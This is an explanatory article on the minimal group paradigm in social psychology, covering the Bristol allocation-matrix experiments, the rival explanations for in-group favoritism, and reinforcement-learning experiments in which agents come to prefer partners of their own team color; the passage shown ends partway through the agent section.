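# The minimal group paradigm and arbitrary team labels in AI training

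## What is a minimal group, and what did the first experiments find?

The minimal group paradigm is a method in social psychology for finding out how little it takes to make people favor their own group. An experimenter sorts people into two groups on a trivial or random basis, such as a coin toss, and lets each person hand out money or points to members of both. Psychologists call these groups minimal because their members have no shared history, no contact and no common purpose. Henri Tajfel and three colleagues devised the method in Bristol around 1970 and found that most subjects still gave more to their own group.

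The finding raises the question of whether a meaningless label can make a trained AI agent take sides, as it did with schoolboys. Developers often train agents in games where each player has a team color that doesn't affect what the player can do. An agent trained from scratch has no earlier experience of groups and no self-esteem to protect, so any preference for its own color has to come from the training. A language model is different because it learns from text written by people, who often take sides.

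A few terms apply to research on both humans and machines. A marker is a visible sign of group membership, such as a color or a name, that does not itself affect what its bearer can do. The in-group is the group an individual belongs to, and an out-group is any group it does not belong to. In-group favoritism means treating in-group members better than out-group members who are otherwise the same. A footballer who passes to her teammates because they pass the ball back is not showing favoritism in this sense, since her opponents would not pass it back. Much of the difficulty with trained agents is distinguishing favoritism from this kind of behavior.

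### Before Bristol

In the mid-twentieth century, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif showed at boys' summer camps that competing for prizes turned two groups of campers against each other, and that working toward a shared goal reduced the hostility. Tajfel and Turner (1979) later described the conflict in those camps as institutionalized, explicit and objective, meaning that the camp authorities arranged it, it dominated the life of the groups, and one group had to lose. Itesh Sachdev's thesis *Power and Status in Majority-Minority Relations* finds a hint in Sherif's records that people may take sides without these conditions. One group, the Rattlers, wanted to challenge the other as soon as they heard it was there, before anyone had organized a contest. But the boys in each group had been living together, and people tend to like those they know, so the camps could not show the effect of division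 alone.

Rabbie and Horwitz came closer in 1969, with the earliest experiment on arbitrary team colors. According to Brown's *Prejudice* (2011), they divided Dutch schoolchildren who didn't know one another into "green" and "blue" groups of four, supposedly for administrative reasons. In some sessions a coin toss decided which group would get new transistor radios, and the children in those sessions then rated members of their own group more favorably. Children who had only a color in common showed no such bias, and Rabbie and Horwitz concluded that a label alone was not enough to produce it. They later withdrew that conclusion because a larger control group did show a statistically significant difference.

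### The Bristol schoolboys

Tajfel, Billig and colleagues (1971), in *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*, tried to create groups that had nothing but a label. According to Otten (2016), in *The Minimal Group Paradigm and its maximal impact in research on social categorization*, they planned to start with a situation they expected to produce no discrimination, then add features until discrimination appeared. Participants discriminated in the starting situation, before any features were added.

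The first experiment involved 64 boys aged fourteen and fifteen. Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments* records that they came from the same school, year and house, so they already knew each other to some extent. In groups of eight, they watched dots flash onto a screen and estimated how many there were. Each boy then learned in private which group he was in. In the "neutral" condition, the groups were labelled overestimators and underestimators, with no suggestion that either was better. In the "value" condition, the experimenters told the boys that one group's estimates were more accurate than the other's. In both conditions, the experimenters had actually sorted the boys at random.

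Neeson's *Two Key Studies of Prejudice & Discrimination* reports that 48 boys took part in the second experiment, in three sets of sixteen. They looked at twelve paintings by two "foreign painters", Paul Klee and Wassily Kandinsky, and said which they preferred. The experimenters again ignored the answers and assigned each boy at random to the "Klee group" or the "Kandinsky group".

In what looked like a separate task, each boy then went through a booklet and divided money between two other boys, identified only by a code number and a group, for example "Member 74 of Klee group". He did not know who any of these boys were or which group his friends were in, so he could not knowingly help a friend. He could never award money to himself, which ruled out direct greed. Skill at counting dots was no reason to give anyone a larger share. The money was real, but each point was worth only a tenth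 of a penny.

### How an allocation matrix works

The booklets consisted of allocation matrices. Each matrix had two rows of numbers, one for each recipient. The boy had to choose a single column, and the two numbers in it were the payments to the two recipients.

Brown reprints a matrix from the 1971 study, shown below as a boy in the Kandinsky group would have seen it. Only the first two rows appeared in the booklet. The third row adds the two payments, and the fourth subtracts the out-group's payment from the in-group's.

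| Klee boy (out-group) | 25 | 23 | 21 | 19 | 17 | 15 | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kandinsky boy (in-group) | 19 | 18 | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Total | 44 | 41 | 38 | 35 | 32 | 29 | 26 | 23 | 20 | 17 | 14 | 11 | 8 |
| In-group lead | −6 | −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 | +5 | +6 |

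If the boy wants the two recipients to get as much as possible between them, he chooses the left-hand column, where the total is 44. If he wants the most for his own group, he chooses the same column, because 19 is the largest number in the Kandinsky row. If he wants to be fair, he chooses the middle column, which gives 13 to each. If he wants his group to beat the other by as much as possible, he chooses the far-right column, where the Kandinsky boy gets 7 and the Klee boy gets 1.

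That last choice reduces what both boys receive. Let *k* be the number of steps from the left-hand column. The in-group boy gets 19 − *k*, the out-group boy gets 25 − 2*k*, the total is 44 − 3*k*, and the in-group's lead is *k* − 6. Each extra point of lead therefore reduces the in-group boy's payment by one point and the out-group boy's by two. Doing well by your group means choosing the left-hand end of the page and putting your group ahead means choosing the right-hand end, though people usually treat these aims as the same.

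The Kandinsky boys' average choice fell between 13/13 and 12/11 (in-group payment first). Brown points out that this gave the in-group recipient six or seven points less than he could have had, but more than the out-group recipient, and treats it as evidence that the boys wanted a difference in their group's favor. Taken alone, the average is weaker evidence than it seems, because a boy who only wanted to be fair would have chosen 13/13 and also given up six points. Group feeling is needed to explain only the fraction of a step beyond 13/13. Sachdev also cautions that random choices and a preference for certain positions on the page both pull such averages toward the midpoint.

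Printing the matrix a second time with the group labels exchanged gets around this problem. The Kandinsky boy is now in the row that runs from 25 to 1, and the left-hand column has the largest total, the largest in-group payment and the largest lead. A boy who wants fairness picks 13/13 both times. A boy who wants the most money for his group, or for everyone, picks the left-hand column both times. Only a boy who wants the lead has a reason to move from the right end to the left, a shift of twelve columns. John Turner later turned this comparison into a score, the "pull" of one strategy against another, which runs from −12 to +12 and lets each subject serve as his own control. The same method works on a trained agent. Researchers can change only the labels and check whether the agent's behavior changes.

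Otten gives a clearer example of giving up in-group gain, which is awarding 11 to the in-group and 9 to the out-group when 12 and 11 was available. Those are neighboring columns in the matrix above. The 11/9 choice gives both groups less and is less equal, so its only advantage is the in-group's wider lead. Boys who made choices like this cannot simply have been generous to their own group. They were treating the task as a contest, although nobody had announced one and there was nothing to win. This did happen, but how often is less certain. Otten writes that the wish for a lead outweighed the wish for in-group profit "in some instances", which is a much more modest claim than many retellings make.

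### What the boys chose

Sachdev reports that 85 percent of the boys favored their own group in the first experiment and 72 percent did in the second. The favoritism appeared in every condition, so it did not depend on telling the boys that one group was more accurate.

When both recipients belonged to the same group, however, the boys split the points in an essentially fair way, whether that group was their own or the other, Lumen Learning reports. But Sachdev notes that they sought the largest joint total only when both recipients were in their own group. When there was one recipient from each group, they left the experimenters with money that the two recipients could have shared.

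Another matrix that Brown reprints gives a fair idea of how strong the favoritism was. Its columns run from 18/5 to 5/18 and always add up to 23, an odd number, so the boys could neither raise the joint total nor split the points equally. The average choice lay between 14/9 and 13/10 in favor of the in-group, a lead of three to five points out of a possible thirteen, worth less than half a penny. The boys favored their own group, but concern for fairness limited how much, and Otten also stresses how strongly fairness guided their choices. Lumen Learning illustrates the effect with a boy who gives 8 and 3 when he could have given 13 to each. His matrix did allow that choice, but it is far from what the average boy chose.

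### Taking away the last excuse

The 1971 design did not separate the effect of being in a group from the effect of seeming similar to its members. The boys believed that the groups reflected their estimates or their taste in art, so a boy told he was in the Klee group could reasonably suppose that the others in it resembled him. A large body of research finds that people like those who resemble them. The label "overestimator" might even suggest a personality trait, such as generosity.

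In 1973, Billig and Tajfel separated similarity from group membership by openly tossing a coin to assign the groups, so the boys knew the division reflected nothing about anyone. Sachdev reports that these subjects still showed high levels of in-group favoritism, and lists four later studies in which random assignment had the same result. Favoritism also appeared when other experimenters grouped people with others who held different beliefs, or whom they had earlier said they disliked. The random-assignment results are the closest human parallel to team colors, because people don't expect a shirt's color to tell them anything about its wearer.

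A second worry is that the boys may have done what they thought the experimenter wanted, since an adult had divided them into groups and handed them a booklet about groups. St. Claire and Turner tested this in 1982 with three sets of people. The first went through an ordinary minimal group session, the second were also given explicit cues that they were expected to discriminate, and the third were not put in groups but had to predict what subjects would do. Both grouped sets discriminated to a similar degree, and the cues made no detectable difference. The predictors expected fairness and no favoritism. Sachdev takes this as good evidence against the objection, and it is. But by his own account the predictors had never been put in a group themselves, so they may have missed an expectation that is obvious only to people who have.

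Critics also argued that the matrices did not measure the different strategies independently, but researchers designed new ones and replicated the original findings. A harder criticism to answer, which Otten reports, is that such a bare situation draws unrealistic attention to the label. The boy sees two code numbers and two group names, and only the names mean anything. The experiments show that a label can be enough to produce favoritism when there is nothing else to go on, but not how much the label matters when the boy also knows how each recipient has behaved.

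Within those limits, the result has been found in many groups of people, including soldiers in West Germany, American and British undergraduates, and children of seven and eight. *Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, describes a 2025 study by Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup that ran the procedure in 20 countries and found favoritism in every one, though the amount varied. Researchers disagree more about why the favoritism happens and how large it is on average.

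### Five-year-olds in colored shirts

Fourteen-year-old boys have spent years on teams, so their favoritism could be a habit picked up from school and sport. If so, younger children should show less of it. An experiment by Spielman in 2000 seemed to support this. Six-year-olds drew a triangle, square or circle from a bag, were told they belonged to that shape's group, and then divided coins between cups marked with the shapes. They favored their own group only if they had first heard a story about groups getting ready to compete. Adults favored their own group without the story.

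Dunham, Baron and Carey, in *Consequences of "Minimal" Group Affiliations in Children* (2011), suspected that a shape on a cup was too weak a signal, so they put children in shirts instead. They ran three experiments with 140 children, most of them five years old. In the first, with 33 children, the experimenter hid a red coin in one hand and a blue coin in the other, and the child picked a hand. The color of the coin in that hand determined the child's group. The child then put on a shirt of that color and looked at photographs of unfamiliar children, half in red shirts and half in blue.

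The children liked their own color more, rating it 4.3 on a six-point scale against 3.8 for the other. When they could hand out up to five coins between two pictured children, 58 percent favored their own color and 21 percent favored the other, a result that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Color made no difference when the experimenter asked which of two children had done something kind or something naughty. The largest effect came from a reaction-time test of how quickly children could sort pictures of their own group together with pleasant words, but only 23 of the 33 children gave usable data on it. The children's preference for their own gender was about twice as strong as their preference for their own shirt color, and girls accounted for most of the gender preference.

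The second experiment, with 43 children, dropped the group names, so the experimenter said "someone wearing an orange shirt" instead of "the orange group". The gap in liking shrank, with average ratings of 4.5 for the children's own color and 4.2 for the other. The sharing of coins no longer differed from chance, with 51 percent favoring their own color and 40 percent the other, but the children did expect more generosity from children in their own color. In the third experiment, children were more likely to take in good information about their own group.

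Dunham and colleagues conclude that the effect is present at five and that Spielman's procedure was too subtle to catch it. That seems right for liking and memory. But for sharing coins, which is what Spielman measured, their evidence is one borderline result and one null result, close to what he found. The distinction matters for machines because experiments on trained agents mostly record what an agent does to its partners, and have no equivalent of the smiling faces children pointed at to show liking. Whether the color comes with a name also seems to matter. A game-playing agent may see only colored pixels, which puts it closer to the children in the second experiment, whereas a language model receives the group as a word.

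### Terms for the AI experiments

Many of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and comes to repeat those that earned reward. The reward is just a number that the designers attach to events, such as one point for every apple the agent collects. Training produces a policy, the rule that turns what the agent observes into what it does. In most modern systems the policy is a neural network, a large set of numbers that training adjusts to make well-rewarded actions more likely. If the agent observes another player's color, the policy can come to depend on that color.

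To test an agent without changing it, researchers save a copy and turn off its learning. This frozen copy still acts, but its policy doesn't change during the test, so they can run it through the same scene a thousand times with red partners and a thousand times with blue. A schoolboy can't be tested this way because he remembers the first booklet when he opens the second.

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Instruction tuning trains the model further on examples of requests and good responses, so that it tends to carry out a request when it might otherwise have just continued the text. The prompt is the text that a user or an experimenter gives the model. In a minimal group experiment on a language model, the prompt replaces the coin and the shirt. The experimenter writes that the model belongs to the blue group,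 sets out a matrix, and asks for a column.

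## Why do people favor a group that means nothing?

The boys in Bristol could not award money to themselves, but each received whatever the other boys had awarded him. The two leading explanations of minimal group favoritism differ on whether this mattered. According to social identity theory, the boys had begun to see themselves as members of their group and wanted it to come out ahead, regardless of who was paying them. According to the theory of bounded generalized reciprocity, each boy favored his group because he expected its members to favor him in return. A less developed explanation, which Tajfel once held, is that people bring to the laboratory habits they learned in groups that did matter, such as families, school classes and sports teams.

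### Wanting your group to come out ahead

Tajfel and Turner developed social identity theory in the 1970s, largely to explain the Bristol results. Tajfel defined a social identity as the part of a person's self-concept that comes from knowing she belongs to a group, together with the value and emotion she attaches to belonging (quoted in Everett, Faber and Crockett, 2015, *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism*). A girl who hears that she is in the Klee group begins to think of the people in the room as Klees and Kandinskys, and for the moment she sees herself less as an individual and more as a Klee. Since she wants to think well of herself, she wants the Klees to compare well with the Kandinskys. The experiment lets the groups differ only in money, so she gives the Klees more of it.

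This explains why some boys accepted less money for their own group to widen its lead over the other. It also predicts that people should favor their group even when their own pay doesn't depend on anyone in it. People who feel more attached to the group should favor it more, and favoring it should raise their self-esteem.

Perreault and Bourhis (1999), in *Ethnocentrism, Social Identification, and Discrimination*, report that minimal group experiments have supported the prediction about attachment. This support is weaker than it looks, because a person might also feel attached to a group that she expects to treat her well. The prediction about self-esteem is hard to test because, as Lemyre and Smith (1985) point out in *Intergroup Discrimination and Self-Esteem in the Minimal Group Paradigm*, joining a group or just having a meaningful task might raise self-esteem without any discrimination.

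Tajfel and Turner expected people to favor their own group under certain conditions, such as when members can't leave and the ranking of the groups is open to change (Durrheim, Quayle and colleagues, 2016, *Investigating the Evolution of Ingroup Favoritism Using a Minimal Group Interaction Paradigm*). Members of a low-ranking group who see the ranking as fair and permanent may even favor the group above them. These conditions make the theory more realistic but harder to refute, since a defender can claim they weren't met whenever favoritism fails to appear.

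### Expecting favors in return

Jaap Rabbie, who had run the 1969 experiment with green and blue groups, thought Tajfel had dismissed self-interest too quickly, since each Klee would end up with more if all the Klees favored Klees. Rabbie, Schot and Visser later told each participant that their money would come entirely from their own group, entirely from the other group, or from both. Durrheim and colleagues report that participants gave the most to whichever group they depended on, even when it was the other group, which is difficult to explain by a wish to see one's own group ahead.

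Toshio Yamagishi, a social psychologist at Hokkaido University, developed this idea into bounded generalized reciprocity. Reciprocity is generalized when the person who returns a favor need not be the one who received it. For example, a villager lends a ladder to one neighbor, and a year later another neighbor, who has heard that she is generous, lends her a cart. Reciprocity is bounded when it is limited to members of the group. Yamagishi and his colleagues argue that people assume by default that any group works this way, an assumption they call the group heuristic. Someone who follows it treats members of her group well to keep a good reputation among them. Yamagishi adds that the heuristic can sustain itself, because once most members of a closed group favor one another, anyone who doesn't will lose out.

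If this is right, favoritism should disappear when the group can't reward a person or can't find out what she did.

### Taking away the reward

Karp, Jin and colleagues (1993), in *Raising the Minimum in the Minimal Group Paradigm*, tested whether favoritism depends on how participants are rewarded. Some participants went through the usual procedure, allocating money to others and receiving what others allocated to them. The rest also allocated money, but the experimenters told them they would get a fixed sum whatever others decided. Participants in the usual procedure favored their own group, and those on a fixed sum did not. Social identity theory predicts favoritism in both conditions, since participants in both could compare their group with another.

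Self-interest is a strange explanation even for the usual procedure, because favoring one's group doesn't increase one's own reward. Everyone allocates in private, so nobody can respond to anyone else's generosity. Karp and colleagues accept this but argue that the procedure leads people to think, wrongly, that favoring their group could benefit them. Jin, Yamagishi and Kiyonari (1996) followed this up with two experiments in *Bilateral dependency and the minimal group paradigm*. In the first, favoritism again appeared only among people whose own reward depended on others. In the second, it appeared only among people who felt an illusion of control over what others would do.

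However, people who receive a fixed payment have no stake in the outcome, so they may feel more like referees than members of the group. Durrheim and colleagues note that depending on other people makes a person more likely to see them as a group. By removing that dependence, Karp and colleagues may have weakened participants' sense of belonging, in which case social identity theory would also predict less favoritism.

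### Taking away the audience

Changing who knows about the groups avoids this problem because it doesn't change the participant's own membership or payment. In 1997, Jin and Yamagishi had people play a prisoner's dilemma with a member of their own minimal group. In this game, both players do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each does best by refusing while the other cooperates. Some participants knew that their partner also knew they were in the same group, while others knew that the partner did not. Imagawa, Nishina and colleagues (2026) recount in *Ingroup Favoritism and Outgroup Non-Cooperation in a Stag Hunt Coordination Game* that participants favored the in-group only when both sides knew. When the partner didn't know, they cooperated with an in-group member about as often as with an out-group member.

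People may expect less cooperation from a partner who doesn't know they share a group, which could explain this result. Yamagishi and Mifune ruled out that explanation in 2008 with a dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the division, so the divider has nothing to expect from the recipient. Dividers still gave more to their own group only when the recipient knew which group the divider belonged to.

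Mifune, Hashimoto and Yamagishi (2010), in *Altruism toward in-group members as a reputation mechanism*, then kept the recipients ignorant and tried to bring the favoritism back. Dividers had 900 yen, about eight dollars, and could keep 800, 600 or 450 of it. Those whose computer screen showed a drawing of a kabuki actor's eyes favored their own group, and the others did not. The drawing didn't make their decisions any less anonymous, and the experimenters had explained how they protected that anonymity, so the dividers can't have been calculating a real risk. Mifune and colleagues conclude that the eyes triggered a habit of protecting one's reputation.

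### The identity theorists' reply

Defenders of social identity theory respond with cases in which people favor their own group without a reward. Durrheim and colleagues report that in an experiment by Gaertner and Insko, men favored their own group only when they depended on others for their money, but women favored it either way. Simpson studied the second player in a prisoner's dilemma played in turns, who already knows whether the first player cooperated. Simpson still found favoritism, and concluded that it came from belonging to the group.

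Yamagishi's side replied to Simpson that a second player can still worry about her reputation. *Adaptive foundation of group based reciprocity* (2010) describes an experiment in which 89 second players faced a first player who had cooperated fully. The second players favored their in-group only if the first player knew which group they belonged to.

A result from Yamagishi's laboratory fits neither theory well. In *On-going group interactions, ingroup favoritism, and reward allocation experiment*, Makimura and Yamagishi repeated the 1993 experiment with groups whose members interacted. People favored their group even when their own reward did not depend on it. Their questionnaire answers showed that they wanted their fellow members to gain and were not trying to widen the gap between the groups. They said they did this because they liked those particular people, which is different from identifying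 with the group.

Platow, Grace and Smithson found that dividing people into groups is enough to make them feel dependent on each other. An experimenter may therefore be unable to create a sense of membership without also creating some expectation of favors, or to remove that expectation without weakening the sense of membership. The experiments that vary what participants know about each other's group come closest to separating the two. They support Yamagishi's explanation, although he and his collaborators ran most of them.

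### How large the effect is

Balliet, Wu and De Dreu (2014), in *In-group favoritism in cooperation*, combined the results of experiments on both minimal and real groups. They measured favoritism as *d*, the difference between average cooperation with the in-group and with the out-group, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual results vary). Overall *d* was 0.32, a small to medium effect. If cooperation follows a bell curve, this means that a randomly chosen act toward an in-group member is more generous than one toward an out-group member about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no favoritism.

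The effect was 0.42 in games where each player's earnings depended on the other's choice and 0.19 in games where they didn't, such as the dictator game. It was also larger when both players knew who belonged to which group and when they moved at the same time. These results fit bounded generalized reciprocity, but the strict form of that theory predicts no favoritism when the giver can get nothing back. Everett and colleagues therefore take the 0.19 as evidence that expected returns can't fully explain the effect. Concern for reputation could still explain some of it, since recipients in many dictator games know the giver's group. Balliet and colleagues also found that the favoritism came more from helping one's own group than from withholding help from the other.

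Imagawa and colleagues measured expectations directly, with 287 people recruited online in Japan in November 2025. They used a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is the best choice for anyone confident that their partner will cooperate too. If both players cooperated, each got 200 yen. A player who refused got 100 yen for certain, and one who cooperated alone got nothing. The experimenters put everyone in the Klee group, but participants believed they had a Klee partner, a Kandinsky partner, or a partner whose group they didn't know.

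| Partner | Participants who cooperated | Participants who expected the partner to cooperate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In-group | 78% | 81% |
| Group unknown | 71% | 71% |
| Out-group | 66% | 67% |

People who expected more from the in-group were far more likely to favor it, while how much they cared about each group's earnings did not predict favoritism. However, participants stated their expectations after choosing, so some may have adjusted them to match their choice. Participants also cooperated less with the out-group than with strangers. Bounded generalized reciprocity doesn't predict this difference, because out-group members and strangers are equally outside the group. Imagawa and colleagues acknowledge that the difference may be due to chance.

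In this game, cooperating earns more on average than refusing whenever the partner's chance of cooperating is above one half. At 66 percent, cooperating earns an average of 132 yen, while refusing earns 100. If real out-group partners had cooperated as often as participants expected, a player who wanted the most money should have cooperated with both groups.

### Habits from outside the laboratory

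Before Tajfel explained his results by self-esteem, he thought that people in his experiments were trying to act appropriately. Durrheim and colleagues quote his early view that people act on "the *social expectations* with which they enter an experiment". On this view, boys at an English school had learned both to stand by their team and to be fair, and their allocations were a compromise between the two. In work by Berkowitz in 1994, participants thought that the procedure called for favoring their own group, and they acted accordingly. This supports Tajfel's early view and weakens the earlier evidence that participants weren't trying to please the experimenter.

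If favoritism comes from learned norms, reminding people of different norms should change it. *Moderators of Intergroup Discrimination* (Pechar and Kranton, 2017) reviewed more than four decades of minimal group experiments. According to a summary by Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues, people discriminated more after being primed with loyalty or competition, and less after being reminded of equality. They also discriminated more when they thought they had chosen their group. A learned habit should also be strongest in quick decisions. In Maeda and Hashimoto's *Time Pressure and In-group Favoritism in a Minimal Group Paradigm* (2020), people favored their group in a prisoner's dilemma when they decided intuitively, but not when they had to deliberate. An inborn tendency might produce the same pattern, so this result doesn't show that favoritism is learned.

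If favoritism comes from learned norms, it should also differ between societies. Falk and colleagues found more favoritism in the United States than in Japan in 2014. In the 20-country study by Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup, the amount varied with how individualistic a society was and how effective its government was, though sometimes in directions that earlier theories had not predicted. But favoritism appeared in all 20 countries, so if people learn it, they do so nearly everywhere. Pechar and Kranton found limited evidence that younger children discriminate more than older ones, which is also a problem for this account because younger children have had less time to learn. A Yale psychologist, whose review was covered in the magazine *Orbiter*, concludes that favoritism may be an instinct triggered by belonging to a group.

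Not everyone responds to a minimal group. Kranton and colleagues reported in 2020 that some people are consistently "groupy": they favor their own side in politics and also tend to favor a minimal group, while other people do neither. A small average effect may therefore reflect a strong bias in a minority and little or none in the majority, rather than a weak bias that everyone shares.

### How a meaningless shape came to predict behavior

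Most minimal group experiments end before participants can learn what the groups are like. In *The Coevolution of Cultural Groups and Ingroup Favoritism*, Efferson, Lalive and Fehr (2008) ran an experiment for 80 periods without assigning anyone to a group. They gave participants a problem that a meaningless symbol could help solve, and observed whether groups formed around the symbol.

The experimenters divided ten players at random into two pools of five. Players in the same pool met in pairs, and each chose A or B. In one pool, two players who both chose A earned 41 points each, and two who both chose B earned 21. In the other pool, these payoffs were reversed. In both pools, players whose choices differed got 1 point each. In every period, one player from each pool switched to the other, and nobody knew who had moved. If the pools had stayed fixed, everyone would soon have learned which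 choice earned more.

Each period had four steps:

1. Every player chose A or B, and also chose a shape to display, either a triangle or a circle. The shape had no direct effect on anyone's payoff.
2. One player from each pool switched pools.
3. Every player asked for either a partner with her own shape or any partner, in both cases from her current pool.
4. The experimenters paired the players and paid them.

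Suppose players with triangles have come to choose A and players with circles B. In the pool where A earns the most points, a triangle player has four possible partners: three with triangles and a newcomer with a circle who has chosen B. With a random partner, she earns 41 points three times out of four and 1 point otherwise, an average of 31. If she asks for a partner with a triangle, she earns 41.

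This works only if shape and choice are linked, and at the start they hardly were. Efferson and colleagues measured the link as a covariance, which is the share of players who choose A and have a triangle, minus the share expected if the two were unrelated. When half the players choose A and half have triangles, the size of the covariance ranges from 0 for no link to 0.25 for a perfect one. The link could grow because players tended either to keep both their choice and their shape or to change both, and were most likely to keep both after earning 41 points.

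In a control treatment, the experimenters gave every player a random shape each period, so shapes could never predict choices. These players asked for a partner with their own shape about half the time throughout. When players kept the shapes they had chosen, shapes came to predict choices better, and requests for a partner with the same shape rose to 87 percent in the last five periods. These players earned an average of 27.5 points a period, compared with 20.8 in the control treatment.

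Players could ask for a partner with their own shape for free, so the control players might have been indifferent or might have really liked their own shape. A second experiment therefore charged players one point whenever they asked for a same-shape partner and got one. In one version, A and B had the same payoffs in both pools, so players had no problem that the shapes could help them solve. In another, players had to keep the shape they first chose for all 80 periods, even if they switched between A and B.

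| Treatment | Did shape come to predict choice? | Cost of a same-shape partner | Same-shape requests in later periods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Players keep their chosen shape | Yes | None | 87% (last five periods) |
| Random shape each period | No | None | About 50% |
| Players keep their chosen shape | Yes | 1 point | 55–60% |
| A and B pay the same | No, everyone came to choose A | 1 point | 15–25% |
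| One shape for all 80 periods | No lasting increase | 1 point | 15–25% |

Most players were willing to pay for a partner of their own shape only when shape helped predict the partner's behavior. Efferson and colleagues suggest that a few of the others may have had a weak taste for their own shape, which would be the closest match here to what happened in Bristol. But unlike the Bristol boys, who never found out how members of either group behaved, these players had 80 periods to discover that a shape was useless. Where A and B paid the same, requests for partners of the same shape fell steadily.

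### Markers that carry information

A marker carries information only when partners with different markers are likely to behave differently. It can start to carry information without affecting what its bearer can do, as the triangles did. Its usefulness also depends on what else a person can see. A player who could see her partner's choice in advance would not need to know his shape.

Most of what Efferson and colleagues call in-group favoritism is what economists call statistical discrimination, which means choosing partners by a visible feature because it has gone along with good behavior in the past. It isn't favoritism in the strict sense, because by the later periods players marked with triangles and players marked with circles were behaving differently. An agent with no self-esteem or reputation to protect could learn to do this from reward alone.

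Favoritism can also create the information that would justify it. If everyone in two arbitrary groups cooperates more with their own members, a shared marker predicts cooperation, even though neither group is more cooperative than the other. Because of this circle, which Yamagishi describes, an observer can't tell from people's choices whether they like a marker for its own sake or have learned what it predicts. In the last five periods of the game run by Efferson and colleagues, nearly nine in ten players asked for partners with their own shape. The researchers could attribute this to what the shapes predicted only because they had also run the game with shapes that predicted nothing.

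## Can an agent with no social instincts learn to prefer its own color?

Every participant in a minimal group experiment, even a five-year-old, has an evolved brain and years of experience living among other people. This makes it hard to tell whether favoritism needs a special social motive or can come from ordinary learning. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022), in *Learning agents that acquire representations of social groups*, suggested using artificial agents that have a general-purpose learning method and form their own representations of groups from experience. Köster, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2025), in *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior*, ran an experiment of this kind at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto. The agents were blank slates ("tabula rasa" in Latin) in that they began with random networks and learned only from playing the game. They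 learned to prefer partners of their own color, then gradually lost the preference with more training.

### A game about matching

Each of the eight red and eight blue agents had its own neural network. Eight agents at a time played in a small two-dimensional world. Each received an 88-by-88-pixel image of its surroundings and chose among eight actions, such as moving, turning and firing a short-range "interaction beam". Nobody programmed the networks to recognize other agents.

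Red, green and blue resources appeared at random. An agent collected one by walking over it, and then wore a headband showing that it was ready to interact. If its beam hit another ready agent, both earned a reward proportional to the dot product of what they held, which is found by multiplying their counts of each resource and adding the results. If an agent has five green items, the dot product is 20 with a partner who has four green items and zero with a partner who has four blue ones. The agents' own colors did not affect the reward. After the interaction, both agents froze for 16 frames, disappeared for 50 and came back at a starting point.

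The agents played the same game on two servers. On the in-group server, all eight players had the same color. On the mixed server, Köster and colleagues varied the ratio of the two colors from 8:0, which meant no contact between the colors, to 4:4. At the standard ratio of 6:2, agents spent about half their episodes on each server.

Even on the mixed server, most of an agent's companions were its own color on average. At 6:2, an agent is in the majority three times out of four, with two players of the other color among its seven companions, and otherwise in the minority, with six. The average is three out of seven, or 43 percent, and including time on the in-group server lowers it to 21 percent. If agents always divide their time evenly between servers, the same calculation gives 12.5 percent at 7:1 and 29 percent at 4:4.

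Interactions during the game are an imperfect measure of preference, since a red agent may meet mostly reds only because reds approach it. Köster and colleagues therefore regularly put a frozen copy of an agent in a small arena with two motionless agents, one red and one blue, both wearing the headband. An unbiased agent would choose its own color half the time. The bias score is how far the agent's rate of choosing its own color is from one half, so it runs from 0 for no preference to 0.5 for always choosing the same color.

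### Preference, contact and color

In five training runs with six agents of one color and two of the other, agents interacted with their own color more than chance would predict. This was true even of the minority agents, who each had one possible partner of their own color and six of the other. The difference between same-color and mixed interactions was large compared with the variation between runs (*t* = 13.7 for the majority and 12.1 for the minority).

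The true preference may be stronger than it appears from these numbers. Six agents of one color and two of the other make 15 majority pairs, one minority pair and 12 mixed pairs, so random meetings would be mixed 12 times in 28. Köster and colleagues used 12 in 44 as the chance level. Unless they counted mixed meetings differently in their logs, that level is too low and makes mixed meetings look more common, relative to chance, than they were.

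In the tests on frozen copies, agents of both colors also preferred their own color, and the preference shrank as training went on. Köster and colleagues then varied the conditions, and the results are below. The *F* statistic compares the effect being tested with the variation among similar agents, and would be close to 1 if there were no effect.

| Setting | Own-color bias | What *F* tests | *F* |
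| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Largest at 8:0, smaller with more contact | Whether contact changes the bias | 600.3 |
| More similar colors | Smaller | Whether color similarity changes the effect of contact | 59.96 |
| Wall between the colors | Very high | Whether there is any bias overall | 2,457.4 |
| Cells shared by red and blue | None, except at 8:0 | Whether contact changes the bias | 109.1 |

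These values are less decisive than they look, because in the standard setting they come from six red and six blue agents per ratio. Those agents also trained together, so they influenced one another's learning. The five runs at 6:2 are better evidence that the preference would appear again.

To test the effect of similarity, Köster and colleagues replaced red and blue with two shades of purple. They used two such pairs, one with colors a third closer together than red and blue and the other with colors two thirds closer, measured by the amounts of red, green and blue light in each color.

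The wall let agents see the other color but not interact with it, and their bias stayed very high. Psychologists have found that people come to like things just by seeing them often, which is called the mere exposure effect. Seeing the other color was not enough for the agents, which needed rewarding interactions with it to become less biased.

The last layout divided the world into eight cells. Seven of them had one starting point for a red agent and one for a blue agent, so an agent usually had either a partner of the other color or nobody. The bias disappeared, even though agents interacted mostly with the other color and should have come to prefer it if preference simply followed the amount of practice. An agent seems to need only enough practice with each color to avoid a bias, and extra practice seems to make little difference.

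### How unequal practice becomes a preference

At the start of training, a red agent fires its beam more or less at random. Occasionally the beam hits a ready partner and the agent gets a reward. Training then changes the network so the agent is more likely to do the same when it sees something similar. At 6:2, about four in five of its possible partners are red, so it usually sees a red figure when it is rewarded. It becomes good at approaching red figures before it has had much practice with blue ones.

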